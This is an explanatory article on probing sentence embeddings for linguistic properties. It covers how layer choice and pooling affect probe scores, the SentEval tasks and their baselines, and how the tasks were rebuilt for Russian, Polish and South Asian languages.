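# Probing multilingual sentence embeddings for linguistic properties, and how layer and pooling affect the results

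## Sentence embeddings, layers, pooling and probes

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents a whole sentence. Language models produce these vectors so that computers can compare sentences using arithmetic. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Search engines, clustering tools and systems that pair up translations use them. A multilingual model places sentences from dozens or hundreds of languages in the same vector space, so a question in Swahili can match an answer in English.

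The numbers in a sentence embedding have no labels, so nobody can tell from the 300th entry whether the sentence was in the past tense. Researchers instead train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict such a property from the vector, and measure its accuracy on new sentences. Since about 2016 they have done this for sentence length, word order, tense, the depth of the grammatical tree and many other properties, at first in English and later in other languages. The probe's accuracy depends on the model, but also on which layer the experimenter takes vectors from and how they turn many vectors into one before training the probe.

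### From a sentence to token vectors

Multilingual E5-large is an embedding model from Microsoft. It has 24 layers and represents each token in a sentence such as "The dogs barked." with 1,024 numbers, according to *GATech at AbjadGenEval Shared Task* (2026), a competition entry that used the model to detect machine-written Arabic.

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The dogs barked." might become "The", "dogs", "bark", "ed" and the full stop. The tokenizer also adds a marker at each end, making seven tokens. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and adds a signal for the token's position. Many researchers count this stage as layer 0, as *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does. At this stage, "dogs" in a given position gets the same vector whatever the rest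 of the sentence contains.

Each of the 24 layers computes a new vector for every token in two steps. In the attention step, the layer adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from all seven tokens, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After one layer, the vector for "dogs" contains some information from "bark", and after 24 layers it combines information from the whole sentence. A token vector therefore belongs to one token at one layer, and this sentence has 175 of them (seven tokens at 25 levels, counting layer 0).

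E5 is an encoder, so each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. In a decoder, the type of model used in chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A decoder's vector for "The" therefore contains no information about "dogs" at any layer, and only the last token can draw on the whole sentence.

### Pooling

Pooling combines a layer's token vectors into one vector. Suppose a layer produces the token vectors x₁ = (1, 4), x₂ = (3, 0) and x₃ = (2, −1). The four usual pooling rules below each give a different sentence embedding s, where n is the number of tokens.

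| Pooling | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | (2, 1) |
| Maximum | s[j] = largest of x₁[j], x₂[j], …, xₙ[j], for each position j in the vector | (3, 4) |
| First-token | s = x₁ | (1, 4) |
| Last-token | s = xₙ | (2, −1) |

Every token affects the mean. Max pooling can produce a vector that no token had, as in the example, where the 3 comes from the second token and the 4 from the first. First-token and last-token pooling keep only one token's vector. In a transformer, that vector may still contain information about the whole sentence, because attention can carry information from other tokens into it. In encoders, the first token is normally the start marker, and papers often call first-token pooling "CLS pooling" after the marker's name in BERT.

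Neither the mean nor the maximum changes if the same token vectors arrive in a different order. With fixed word vectors this makes "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identical. With transformer vectors, word order can survive the averaging, because position has already shaped each vector. (DCT coefficients, which weight the tokens along a cosine wave, are an attempt to keep more of the order.)

The pooling rule can matter a lot at layer 0. The start marker has the same vector there in every sentence, so no probe can do better than chance with first-token pooling. In models that add position signals at this layer, the end marker's vector varies only with its position, so it encodes only the number of tokens. In these models, a probe for sentence length would therefore fail with first-token pooling but could succeed with last-token pooling.

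*EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., 2025) tested attention pooling, in which training sets each token's weight, and found that the plain mean did better overall. The Arabic competition entry's developers tried learned mixtures of several layers before settling on the mean of the last layer.

Combining E5's 25 levels with four pooling rules gives 100 different vectors for "The dogs barked." E5's developers trained it to make the mean of the last layer useful. The other 99 vectors are by-products of that training, but a researcher can probe them just as easily.

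### The models

Most of the multilingual evidence concerns a handful of models:

- fastText word vectors, which Facebook first released in 2016, give each word one fixed vector regardless of its neighbours. Averaging them produces a bag of vectors, the standard simple baseline. There are no layers to choose from.
- LASER (Facebook, 2018) comes out of machine translation. A recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another, runs over the sentence in both directions, and maximum pooling produces the embedding. It covers 93 languages.
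- mBERT (Google, 2018) is a 12-layer transformer encoder. Google trained it on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, mainly to fill in hidden words.
- XLM-R (Facebook, 2019) follows the same fill-in-the-blank recipe on far more text, from the web, in 100 languages. It has 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one.
- LaBSE (Google, 2020) is an encoder whose training pulls a sentence and its translation towards the same vector, in 109 languages. It uses first-token pooling.
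- Multilingual E5 (Microsoft, 2023) adds training on pairs of related texts. The large instruction-following version starts from the weights of XLM-R large, as *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) notes.
- Embedding models built on decoder models start from a text generator and retrain it to produce embeddings. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), for instance, builds on a small decoder from the Qwen family and supports more than 119 languages.

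LASER, LaBSE and E5 each have an official sentence embedding, which their developers trained. mBERT and XLM-R have no general-purpose sentence embedding, so researchers who probe them must construct one by choosing a layer and a pooling method. A low score for mBERT may therefore reflect those choices as much as the model.

Most of the top embedding models in practical use are now derived from decoders. *Bekko Embedding* (2026), an article about making multilingual models as small as possible, still recommends multi-billion-parameter models to anyone with the hardware to run them. In *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (2026), Oldridge describes an open model family, with 8-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions, that had state-of-the-art results on the retrieval benchmark RTEB at the end of November 2026.

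Recent leading models use different pooling methods. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) keeps the decoder's one-way attention, appends an end marker to the text and uses that marker's vector from the last layer. This is the natural choice with one-way attention, because only the last token can draw on the full text. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) uses mean pooling, citing earlier research in which simple pooling rules had worked well. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) also uses mean pooling, after switching a Gemma 4 decoder to two-way attention, which makes it an encoder for the purposes of this section.

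*Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), a model for matching sentences across languages, uses the first token instead. In a direct comparison, its error rate on a hard translation-matching test was 8.77% with first-token pooling and 9.25% with the mean. The gap is small, and of two earlier models in the same line of work, SONAR's developers had favoured the mean and MEXMA's the first token. All of these comparisons measure usefulness for tasks such as search, not how well each pooling rule preserves linguistic properties such as the tense of the main verb.

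### How a probe works

A typical experiment, here for tense, goes as follows.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay as they are throughout, so that the test concerns what is already in the vectors.
2. Gather sentences with known labels, in this case "past" or "present" for the main verb. For each of their tasks, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for tuning and testing, with equal numbers in every class.
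3. Run each sentence through the model, take the token vectors of one layer, pool them and store the result with its label.
4. Train a small classifier on the training vectors.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test sentences, which played no part in training.
6. Compare that accuracy with chance.

To study another layer or another pooling rule, the researcher goes back to the third step and trains a fresh probe.

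The classifier is usually logistic regression or a small neural network, known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p(past) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b))

Here s is the sentence embedding, w is the list of weights, w·s is the sum of the products and b is the constant. With weights (2, −1) and a constant of −1, the mean-pooled toy vector (2, 1) gives a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the probe predicts "past". For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, training finds the 1,025 values (1,024 weights and the constant) that make the predicted probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible.

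Logistic regression can only separate classes with a flat boundary, while an MLP can learn a curved one because it has a layer of intermediate units between the vector and the answer. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how directly the vectors encode a property. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of probe on single token vectors from three embedding models, using 20,000 English sentences. In the small English model MiniLM, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.89 on parts of speech and non-linear probes reached 0.94. The gaps were similarly narrow in the other two models, one of which was multilingual E5-large. Probes on shuffled inputs stayed near chance. Linear probes could therefore recover most of the information about parts of speech.

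A tense probe can label unseen sentences correctly by memorising individual words. If "barked" is the main verb in both training and test sentences, for example, the probe can learn that this word goes with "past". Conneau and colleagues therefore kept each main-verb form in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

The chance level is the accuracy of guessing without the vector, normally by always choosing the most common class. For tense, which has two equal classes, it is 50%. Tree depth, the number of levels of nested phrases in a sentence's grammatical analysis, has eight classes in the same collection and a chance level of 17.9%. An accuracy of 45% is therefore below chance for tense but well above it for tree depth. Beating chance is still a weak test, and researchers disagree about what a high accuracy means, because a probe learns from its own training data as well as from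 the model's vectors.

### The first sentence probes

Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight published one of the earliest probing studies in 2016. To test whether translation systems learn the grammar of the source language, they trained logistic regression on the systems' sentence vectors to predict properties such as the tense of the main verb and the sequence of phrases at the top of the syntax tree.

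In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) turned the idea into a general way of comparing embeddings in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. Until then, researchers had mostly judged sentence embeddings by their performance in applications such as sentiment classification, which ranked the embeddings but revealed little about what they contained. Adi and colleagues tested for three basic properties: the sentence's length, whether it contains a given word, and which of two given words comes first. They assumed that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a usable way.

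"Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks" compared sentence vectors from a recurrent network, trained to compress a sentence and rebuild it, with plain averages of word vectors. Probes on the network's vectors reached 82% to 87% accuracy on sentence length (in eight bands, against a chance level of 20.1%) and up to 91% on word order. Probes on the averages found the right length band 45% to 65% of the time, which was surprising because an average should contain no information about length.

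Adi and colleagues found that the probe was probably predicting sentence length from the size of the averaged vector. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the score only slightly, so the words themselves were not the main clue. Word vectors point in many directions, and the more of them go into an average, the more they cancel out. If they were independent and centred on zero, the average of n of them would shrink roughly as 1/√n, to half the typical size for four words and to a fifth for 25. Rescaling every finished embedding to size one, as EmbeddingGemma 2 does, would erase this clue.

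Conneau and colleagues built on both lines of work, named the tests "probing tasks" and created a set of ten for English. They also compared two ways of pooling a recurrent network's outputs. After training on English–French translation, the network scored 42.4% on tree depth with last-state pooling, which keeps only the output at the final word, and 51.7% with maximum pooling. They also tested networks with random weights, whose only learned information came from the pretrained word vectors they took as input. With maximum pooling, the untrained network scored 46.2%.

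An untrained network beat a trained one on a test of grammatical structure because it used a different pooling rule. A probing score is supposed to measure what a model has learned, but this ranking depended on pooling, which involves no learning. If the score changes with the layer or the pooling rule, it is unclear what it shows about the model.

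## The ten English probing tasks and what simple baselines score

The ten English tasks that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018 are still in use. They come with SentEval, Facebook's toolkit for evaluating sentence embeddings, so many papers call them the SentEval probing tasks. The original results include scores for averaged word vectors and for untrained networks, which show how well a probe can do without a trained encoder.

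| Task | What the probe must predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length bands the sentence belongs to | "The dogs barked at the postman": shortest band |
| Word content | Which one of 1,000 listed words the sentence contains | The same sentence: "postman", if that word is on the list |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | "What you are doing out there?": changed |
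| Tree depth | The number of levels in the grammatical tree, from 5 to 12 | A 22-token sentence made of short phrases side by side can have a depth of only 5 |
| Top constituents | The sequence of phrases at the top of the tree (19 common sequences, plus "other") | "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared.": adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | "The dogs barked because they hate the postman": past |
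| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | "The dogs chased the postman": plural |
| Object number | Whether the main verb's direct object is singular or plural | The same sentence: singular |
| Semantic odd man out | Whether another word has taken the place of a noun or verb | "if it was real or a spoonful" (originally "ploy"): changed |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories": changed |

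Conneau and colleagues classify sentence length and word content as surface tasks, and bigram shift, tree depth and top constituents as syntactic tasks. They call the other five semantic, though they admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. They count tense and number as semantic because their encoders treated each word as a single unit and had no access to endings such as "-ed" or "-s".

Some later papers have altered the set, so scores are not always comparable between papers. *MoLEx* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, ran all ten tasks on every layer of the encoder RoBERTa. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) used three length bands instead of six, which makes the length task easier. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) left out bigram shift and odd man out because half the sentences in those tasks are deliberately malformed or odd,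 which can cause parsing errors. Researchers have also built versions in other languages.

### Data and controls

The sentences come from a collection of books and are 5 to 28 words long. The Stanford Parser, a program that analyses grammar, supplied the labels for tree depth, top constituents, tense and number. Each task has 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences. The classes are only roughly equal in size, so chance accuracy for tree depth is 17.9% rather than the 12.5% that eight equal classes would give.

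Several controls block easy shortcuts. Because long sentences usually have deep trees, Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences so that length would not predict depth. A classifier given only the number of words scored 18.1% on depth, almost exactly chance. Each target noun in the two number tasks appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, as does each main verb in the tense task.

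In odd man out, the replacement word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs. A simple classifier that used single words and word pairs scored 39.9%, worse than guessing, so it could not detect the replacement from rare pairs. In coordination inversion, the clauses are balanced in length, and no sentence appears in both its original and its inverted form.

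### The scores

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. The last three columns are for one type of recurrent network with maximum pooling: with random weights, trained on English–French translation, and trained to output the Stanford Parser's analysis of a sentence. With last-state pooling, the translation network scored lower on eight of the ten tasks. The bag of vectors averages the same fastText word vectors that the networks take as input.

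| Task | Chance | Human bound | Bag of vectors | Untrained | Translation | Parser output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 100 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 |
| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 98.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 84.0 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 84.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 |
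| Tense | 50.0 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 88.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Odd man out | 50.0 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 85.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

The human bound is an estimate of the best score anyone could reasonably reach. For length and word content it is 100%, because a patient reader could always find the answer. For the tasks with parser labels, one author checked 200 test sentences per task and counted the correct labels. The bound of 85.0% for tense means the parser's label was wrong for 15% of the tense sentences checked.

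Crowd workers supplied the bounds for bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion by judging whether 1,000 sentences from each task were acceptable. These bounds could not reach 100%, because some alterations produce acceptable sentences. For example, in one altered sentence a man pulls out a large round onion instead of a cork. After Conneau and colleagues removed unreliable workers, the odd-man-out bound was based on an average of only 2.5 judgments per sentence.

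The parser-based bounds are also rough. With 200 sentences, the 95% margin of error around 85% is about five percentage points (1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05). The bag of vectors scored 89.1% on tense, which is above the stated bound but within its margin of error.

### Why averaged word vectors do well

An average of word vectors came within half a point of the translation network on tense, even though it doesn't record which verb was the main one. It scored so well because verbs in the same sentence usually share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the majority tense in the sentence. In "She opened the door, looked out and saw that he had gone", a probe can predict "past" without identifying the main verb. Individual word vectors encode tense, so their average shifts towards the more common tense, and the probe only has to detect that shift.

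A probe that went by the majority would therefore get only about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences wrong. Tense is a poor task for distinguishing encoders that represent the main verb from those that do not, since the bag and the three networks in the table score less than two points apart.

Keeping the target words separate does not remove this redundancy. A classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 77.7% on tense. Other past-tense verbs, such as "lied" and "announced", were among its strongest clues for the past tense.

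Number is less redundant. The subject's number matches the majority in 75.9% of test sentences, and the object's in 78.7%. The bag of vectors scored 82.1% on subject number, more than a majority rule would, so its probe must have used other clues too. It probably used verb agreement, since "was" and "were" have different word vectors.

Bacon and Regier (2018), in *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, argued that high scores on the tense task are weak evidence that a network represents sentence structure. They built new test sets in English, Spanish, French and Italian and counted the words in each sentence whose tense conflicted with that of the main clause. "We know who won", for example, has one conflict, because "know" is present tense and "won" is past. In all four languages, the error rate of summed word vectors tended to rise with the number of conflicts. These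 results show that the shortcut of inferring tense from individual words fails on such sentences. They don't show how far trained encoders depend on that shortcut, because Bacon and Regier had not yet tested recurrent networks.

The bag scored well above chance on tree depth and top constituents for a different reason. Conneau and colleagues suggest that word vectors encode abstract features such as parts of speech, which give hints about sentence structure. Questions like "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a question word, and often contain an auxiliary verb too.

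Bigram shift removes these clues, and because an average ignores word order, the bag scored 50.8%. A bag can do better on other word-order tests, such as Adi and colleagues' task, where averaged vectors reached 70% and chance is 50%. Their probe also received the vectors of the two words it had to put in order, and in ordinary English some words tend to come before others.

### Untrained networks

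The untrained network beat the bag of vectors on nine of the ten tasks. Its input vectors already encode tense and number. Its random recurrent weights then change each word's vector according to the surrounding words, which gives the probe rough information about word order.

This explanation does not account for the score of 73.3% on odd man out, where the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues compared the untrained network's answers with those of the crowd workers. The workers judged 62% of the sentences to be unaltered, when only 48% were. The probe on the untrained network made the opposite error, labelling 83% as altered, and there was no clear reason for its mistakes.

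The odd-man-out score may be an artefact of how the experiment was run. Six of the seven trained networks with maximum pooling scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, regardless of how they were trained, while the translation network with last-state pooling scored 52.0%. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran the same ten tasks on their own untrained recurrent networks, which scored 49.7% on odd man out. Conneau and colleagues' untrained network scored 73.0% even with logistic regression, so the type of probe does not explain the gap between the untrained networks.

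One possible cause is padding, the blank symbols that make all the sentences in a batch equally long. Wieting and Kiela report that InferSent, an earlier recurrent encoder by Conneau and others, originally pooled over these blanks as well as the words. The version they trained with corrected padding scored 53.0% on odd man out.

The two papers' results also differ on tree depth. With logistic regression, Conneau and colleagues' untrained network scored 43.1%, about eleven points above their bag of vectors at 32.3%. Wieting and Kiela's untrained network scored 35.6%, about four points above their bag of vectors at 32.0%.

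Wieting and Kiela found that untrained networks scored close to trained ones on tasks that depend mostly on individual words, such as word content, tense and number. The gaps were larger on tasks where word order matters. On bigram shift, their best untrained network scored 62.9% and the best trained encoder 69.4%. On coordination inversion, they scored 63.1% and 68.9%, respectively.

Wieting and Kiela also showed that the usual bag of vectors is too weak a baseline for a large encoder. Using a random matrix to expand each word vector from 300 to 4,096 numbers before pooling raised the word content score from 87.5% to 97.1% and the top constituents score from 62.7% to 71.3%. The random matrix gives the probe more numbers to work with but adds no knowledge of language. They therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size.

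*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher makes B copies of the model with fresh random weights, trains a probe on each and counts the number k of copies that score at least as high as the real model. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied the test to BERT, Google's English encoder. Probes for sentiment on its mean-pooled vectors beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the words themselves. These experiments used only 1,000 sentences for sentiment and 500 for parts of speech, and probes with more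 training data might separate the real model from the copies more clearly. (Selectivity, a related control, keeps the model and gives the probe arbitrary labels instead.)

### Copying the parser's mistakes

The network trained on parser output scored 95.1% on both subject number and object number, above the human bounds of 88.0% and 86.5%. Sampling error in those bounds is too small to explain the gaps. The same parser produced both the network's training data and the labels for these tasks. When the parser mislabels a sentence, a network trained to reproduce its output is likely to encode the same mistake, which the test counts as correct.

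Conneau and colleagues treat the parser-trained network's high scores on tree depth, top constituents, tense and number as a probable artefact, because the labels for those tasks came from a parser. Tasks without parser labels give a fairer comparison. The parser-trained network matched the translation network on odd man out and was 3.5 points behind on coordination inversion. It was 8.4 points ahead on bigram shift, so training on parses seems to make word order easier for a probe to detect.

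### Scores that fall during training

As the translation networks trained, their translations improved but probe accuracy on sentence length fell. Length accuracy must have risen early in training, because the fully trained English–French network still scored 80.1%, compared with 73.3% for the untrained one. Accuracy on word content kept rising, while accuracy on most other tasks levelled off early. Conneau and colleagues interpret the fall in length accuracy as a sign that networks lose this superficial feature as they capture deeper ones.

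*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trade-off across the layers of decoder models such as Llama-3-8B. Length accuracy dropped sharply around the layers where bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion approached their best scores.

An embedding may still contain information about a property when its probing score falls. Conneau and colleagues trained one network to rebuild its input sentence from the embedding, a task that requires information about the words. Yet its word-content score was 17.5%, compared with 91.6% for the bag of vectors. They suggest that the network stores the words in a complex form that the probe could not easily read.

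### Probing scores and practical tasks

Conneau and colleagues also tested whether embeddings that do well on the probing tasks are more useful in practice. The table compares the bag of vectors with two max-pooled recurrent networks, one trained on translation and the other on inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the rest are percentages.

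| Encoder | Word content | Tree depth | Film-review sentiment | Sentence similarity | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of vectors | 91.6 | 37.1 | 78.2 | 70.2 | 83.4 |
| Translation | 58.3 | 51.7 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 89.6 |
| Inference | 87.3 | 41.6 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 86.0 |

The translation network scored highest on tree depth but came last on sentiment and similarity, behind a plain average of word vectors. It did best at sorting questions by type, such as whether they ask for a person or a place.

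Conneau and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between probing and practical tasks across more than 40 embeddings. These measure how similarly two tasks rank the embeddings. Word content correlated positively with every practical task, and odd man out and coordination inversion did so with the next largest number. Sentence length correlated negatively with most practical tasks. Question classification was unusual among the practical tasks in correlating with most of the probing tasks.

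Scores on top constituents and the two number tasks correlated negatively with scores on several sentiment and similarity tests. This may be partly due to the design of those tests. One similarity collection pairs active sentences with passive ones that mean the same thing, and an embedding that strongly reflects sentence structure could place these sentences too far apart.

These correlations are weak evidence about which properties make an embedding useful. Many of the 40 embeddings share an architecture or a training task, so a single successful method can produce a correlation. The inference network, for example, did well on both word content and most practical tasks. Scores on the practical tasks of the time also depended more on good word vectors than on good encoders. Wieting and Kiela found that a trained InferSent beat the best untrained network by an average of only 1.7 points across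 ten of these tasks.

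## Building the tasks in other languages

The ten English tasks rely on good parsers, plentiful text and a fairly fixed word order. Few other languages have all three, so researchers who moved the tasks out of English had to change the labels and sometimes the tasks themselves.

Most of the multilingual results come from four collections. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-PROBE* (Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019) provides test sets in five languages. *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings* (Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska, 2019) provides matching sets for Polish and English. *RuSentEval* (Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues, 2021) contains a larger set of tasks for Russian alone. *INDICSENTEVAL* (Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues, 2024) covers six South Asian languages: Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, which are Indo-European, and Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam,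 which are Dravidian.

| Set | Languages | Source of sentences | Sentences per task | Source of labels | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Probe, 9 tasks | English, French, German, Spanish, Russian | Wikipedia | 120,000 | Automatic parser (UDPipe) | Half the sentences changed in bigram shift and coordination inversion |
| Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska, 9 tasks | Polish, English | A corpus of translated texts | 90,000 | Automatic parser (COMBO) | Equal classes |
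| RuSentEval, 14 tasks | Russian | Wikipedia and news | 120,000 | Automatic analyser for Russian | Equal classes, except in tree depth |
| IndicSentEval, 8 tasks | Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam | Corpora from an Indian machine-translation project | 356 to 12,202 | Annotation already in the corpora | No balancing described; about 20% changed in bigram shift |

### Trees, parsers and scarce data

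The English tree-depth task counts levels of nested phrases. All four teams switched to dependency trees, in which each word is attached to another word, called its head. Ravishankar and colleagues chose them because dependency parsers are faster and cover more languages, and Aravapalli and colleagues had no phrase trees for their languages.

In the dependency tree of "She has starred with many leading actors", the root is "starred". "Actors" depends on "starred", and "with", "many" and "leading" depend on "actors". The longest chain has three words, so the depth is 3. The English task uses phrase depths from 5 to 12, the Russian task uses dependency depths from 5 to 9, and IndicSentEval uses five bands running from 0–2 to 12–20. A "tree depth" score therefore refers to a different quantity in each collection.

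The top-constituents task also had to change, because its labels are ordered sequences of phrases and the order of phrases in Polish is a poor guide to their grammatical roles. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska replaced the sequence with the unordered collection of relations directly below the top word. For the sentence above, these are an auxiliary, a subject and a prepositional phrase. Ravishankar and colleagues dropped the task because sentence structure in Wikipedia varied too little.

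These labels follow Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that uses the same relation names in every language, so one rule can extract the labels for several languages. For the new passive-voice task, for instance, the rule checks whether the main verb has a passive auxiliary attached. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska point out that their procedure works for any language that has enough annotated trees to train a parser.

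Many languages lack an accurate parser. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) note that UDPipe covers only about 100 languages and is considerably less accurate for some of them than for English. A parser's mistakes become wrong labels, and none of the four collections comes with a human check like the one that found 15% of the sampled English tense labels wrong.

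Eger and colleagues built their own Turkish, Russian and Georgian tasks from existing annotated corpora instead of using parsers. As a result, one Turkish task had only 1,642 sentences, and Georgian had no subject-number task because the corpus lacked the necessary annotation.

Even unannotated text can be scarce. Ravishankar and colleagues used no sentence in more than one task, so they needed more than a million suitable sentences per language, and the Arabic Wikipedia was too small to supply them. Smaller datasets also require changes to the tasks. The English word-content task has 1,000 target words. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska cut this to 750 to keep the same number of examples per word, and Eger and colleagues cut it to 30. Random guessing is correct 0.1% of the time with 1,000 equally common words and 3.3% with 30.

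Translating the English sets avoids the shortage of text. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) did this for four tasks in French and Chinese, and recalculated labels such as sentence length on the translations. However, translation can undo the original controls. For example, English sentences chosen so that length does not predict depth may lose that property in Chinese. Translation is also less suitable for tasks that involve detecting two swapped words, because a translator would tend to correct the word order.

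### One form, several meanings

The English noun "sheep" can be singular or plural. Linguists call this kind of overlap syncretism, and it is much more common in languages with many endings. The Russian form "knigi" can mean "books" or "of the book", so its number label has to come from the context.

Mikhailov and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by removing every sentence whose target word could belong to more than one part of speech, in tasks such as tense and number. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the task easier by removing some of the hardest cases. The filter would not remove sentences whose target word is "knigi", because it is always a noun.

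Aravapalli and colleagues kept ambiguous verbs and gave them a label of their own, "any". They added three tasks on the main verb because verbs in these languages carry more grammatical information than English verbs do:

- Gender has four classes: masculine, feminine, neutral and any.
- Number has three: singular, plural and any.
- Person has seven. First, second and third person each have an ordinary and an honorific class, since a verb can show respect for someone's age or status, and the seventh class is "any".

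In one Kannada sentence about schoolboys learning to read and write, the main verb has the labels third person, plural, and "any" gender. Malayalam has no verb tasks because its corpus has no labels for them.

RuSentEval also adds tasks that are not in the English list. Some cover the gender of the subject and object, and the voice and aspect of the main verb (aspect marks whether an action is complete). Another tests for sentences without a grammatical subject, such as the one-word sentence "Smerkaetsya" ("It is getting dark"). Another tests for gapping, where a clause leaves out a repeated verb, as in "I went twice, my sister three times."

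The word content task also changes. A Russian verb has dozens of forms, so Mikhailov and colleagues used 1,000 dictionary entries as the classes. A probe has to connect "spal" ("slept") with "spat'" ("to sleep"), whereas in the English task it only has to recognise a single form.

### Swapped words that leave a correct sentence

Bigram shift assumes that swapping two neighbouring words spoils a sentence, which is usually true in English. *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova, 2021) reports that English allows two of the six possible orders of subject, verb and object, while Russian allows all six.

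In two earlier Russian datasets, Mikhailov and colleagues found acceptable sentences labelled as having incorrect word order. One, from X-Probe, is about Phaedra and Theseus and begins "Fedra zatem povesilas'" ("Phaedra later hanged herself"). The other, from Eger and colleagues, is "Shestoe – zanimatsya nado svoim obrazovaniem", which says that one needs to attend to one's education, with the words for "attend to" and "need" swapped.

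Such labels limit the score a good encoder can reach. Suppose half the sentences contain a swap and a share q of the swaps leave the sentence grammatical. A perfect judge of Russian grammar would call those sentences correct and be marked wrong, so its accuracy would be 1 − q/2, or 80% if 40% of the swaps were harmless. A probe could score higher by detecting word orders that are unusual but correct, but the task would then measure something other than grammar. Nobody has published an estimate of q for the X-Probe data. The encoders tested on it scored at most 58% on bigram shift in any language, too close to chance for faulty labels to make a visible difference.

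Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska omitted the bigram shift task because they expected the same problem in Polish. They tried several kinds of swap on one sentence, and Polish speakers accepted most of the resulting sentences. One sentence is very little evidence, but the finding is consistent with what linguists know about Polish word order.

RuSentEval avoids this problem by swapping words only inside phrases whose order is fixed. Mikhailov and colleagues listed grammatical patterns, including prepositional phrases, compound nouns and phrases with numerals, and reversed words only where a pattern matched. For example, "v shkolu" ("to school") becomes "shkolu v", which no Russian speaker would say. With these swaps, the encoder XLM-R's best score was 86.9% on the Russian task, close to its 85.7% on the English one.

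Choosing sentences by pattern can introduce a new clue to the label. An average of fixed word vectors ignores word order, so it should score 50%, as it did in English. On the Russian task it scored 53.2%. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error at chance is half a percentage point (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005), so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Perhaps the swapped sentences contain more prepositions or numerals than the others.

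Taktasheva and colleagues removed this clue by pairing each altered sentence with its original. Both versions contain the same words, so an average of fixed vectors is the same for both. They made 10,000 pairs for each of three alterations in English, Swedish and Russian: swaps inside phrases, moved clauses and complete shuffles. They used hand-written rules to remove sentences that moving a clause had left intact.

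Those rules may have missed some cases. Their English example of a moved clause is "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her." The sentence is stilted, but its object-subject-verb order is one of the two that they say English allows.

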